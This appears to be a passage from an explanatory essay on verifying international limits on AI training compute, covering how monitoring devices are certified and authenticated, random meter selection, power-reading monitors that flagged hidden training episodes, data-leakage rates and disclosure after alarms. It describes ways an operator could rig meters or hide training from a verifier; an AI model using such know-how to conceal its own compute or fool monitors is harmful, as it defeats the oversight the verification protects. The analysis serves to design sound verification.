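The operator needs to know that the monitoring device releases nothing secret, and the verifier needs to know that its results are true. Specialists in warhead inspection call the operator's check certification and the verifier's check authentication. A device could pass either check and fail the other. For example, a box that always showed a green light would leak nothing, but it would be useless to the verifier. The operator would reject a box that secretly sent every reading to the verifier, even though those readings would be excellent evidence.

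Whoever has the device alone last could also change it after the other side has finished checking it. The sides can reduce this risk by choosing the device at random. Suppose the operator supplies 20 identical meters. The verifier takes five of them to a laboratory, and the two sides draw lots to decide which of the others to install. If the operator had rigged one meter, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of installing it. If it had rigged ten, there would be less than a 2 percent chance that none of the five in the laboratory was rigged. After the draw, neither side should be alone with the chosen meter.

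Cankaya's arrangement avoids much of this, since each side trusts its own computer and treats the other's as hostile. It also relies on both sides wanting to keep the agreement. An ordinary hacker can keep trying after failed attempts, but a state that secretly cheats, or spies through the inspection equipment, may lose the agreement the first time the other side catches it, so several imperfect safeguards could be enough to deter it.

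### Whether an alarm is enough

Keeping the readings from the verifier does not make cheating harder to detect, because a program can analyze them in a sealed room and produce the same result as it would in the verifier's office. Kimpson's monitor reduced about a million current readings from each five-second window to a single score. A verifier who received only the alarms would still have learned of all 188 episodes of hidden training.

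The verifier loses the chance to notice that the monitor has stopped working, as Kimpson's monitor did with a faulty reference. The verifier would therefore need the right to keep testing the monitor with its own training runs.

Keeping the readings would also help. Cankaya points out that a cheat would then have to fool future software as well as today's. To protect customers' data, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might store sensitive records for only a few days. The right period probably depends on the instrument. A site meter that takes 20 readings a second, at 16 bytes each, produces about 10 gigabytes a year and is unlikely to reveal what any user wrote, so the two sides could lock its readings away for years. A coil on one GPU produces about 35 gigabytes a day and might capture much more sensitive information, so there is a stronger case for deleting its recordings quickly.

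How often the verifier gets an answer also affects how much could leak. One yes-or-no answer a second could leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, while one a day would take more than eight months. Baker and colleagues note that even a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm or a little of the users' data. A daily answer would be frequent enough for a site meter, since the test that combines a day of readings needs time to build up evidence anyway.

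Delaying the readings is less attractive. A company might be willing to publish its energy use three months late, when its training schedule is no longer secret. But in the earlier example, a cluster of 100,000 A100s could secretly perform 10²⁶ operations in 32 days, before the readings were published. The verifier could wait for the totals but would need the alarm immediately.

Most disclosure would come after an alarm, when the two sides look for its cause. The computers could first release the time of the event and the size of the change in power. If the operator's explanation didn't fit those details, experts from both sides could look at five minutes of readings in the guarded room, and only after that at the job's code. Every false alarm would reduce the operator's privacy, so the operator has a strong interest in an accurate detector. It would also want a limit on investigations, in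 case the verifier started setting off alarms to see the operator's work.

Confidentiality weakens the check most when the verifier has to measure how much computing was done, because the reruns that tighten the limit on hidden work require the operator's model and data. If the operator refuses to let even a sealed computer use them, the verifier is left with the looser limit.

But more disclosure doesn't always tighten the limit. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the verifier can't work out from any declaration about permitted jobs how little energy the hidden ones might need. For that, it needs facts about the hardware, such as its clock speed and voltage. A trusted reading of the clock speed, which the reruns depend on anyway, would reveal far less about the operator's model than the code or the data would.
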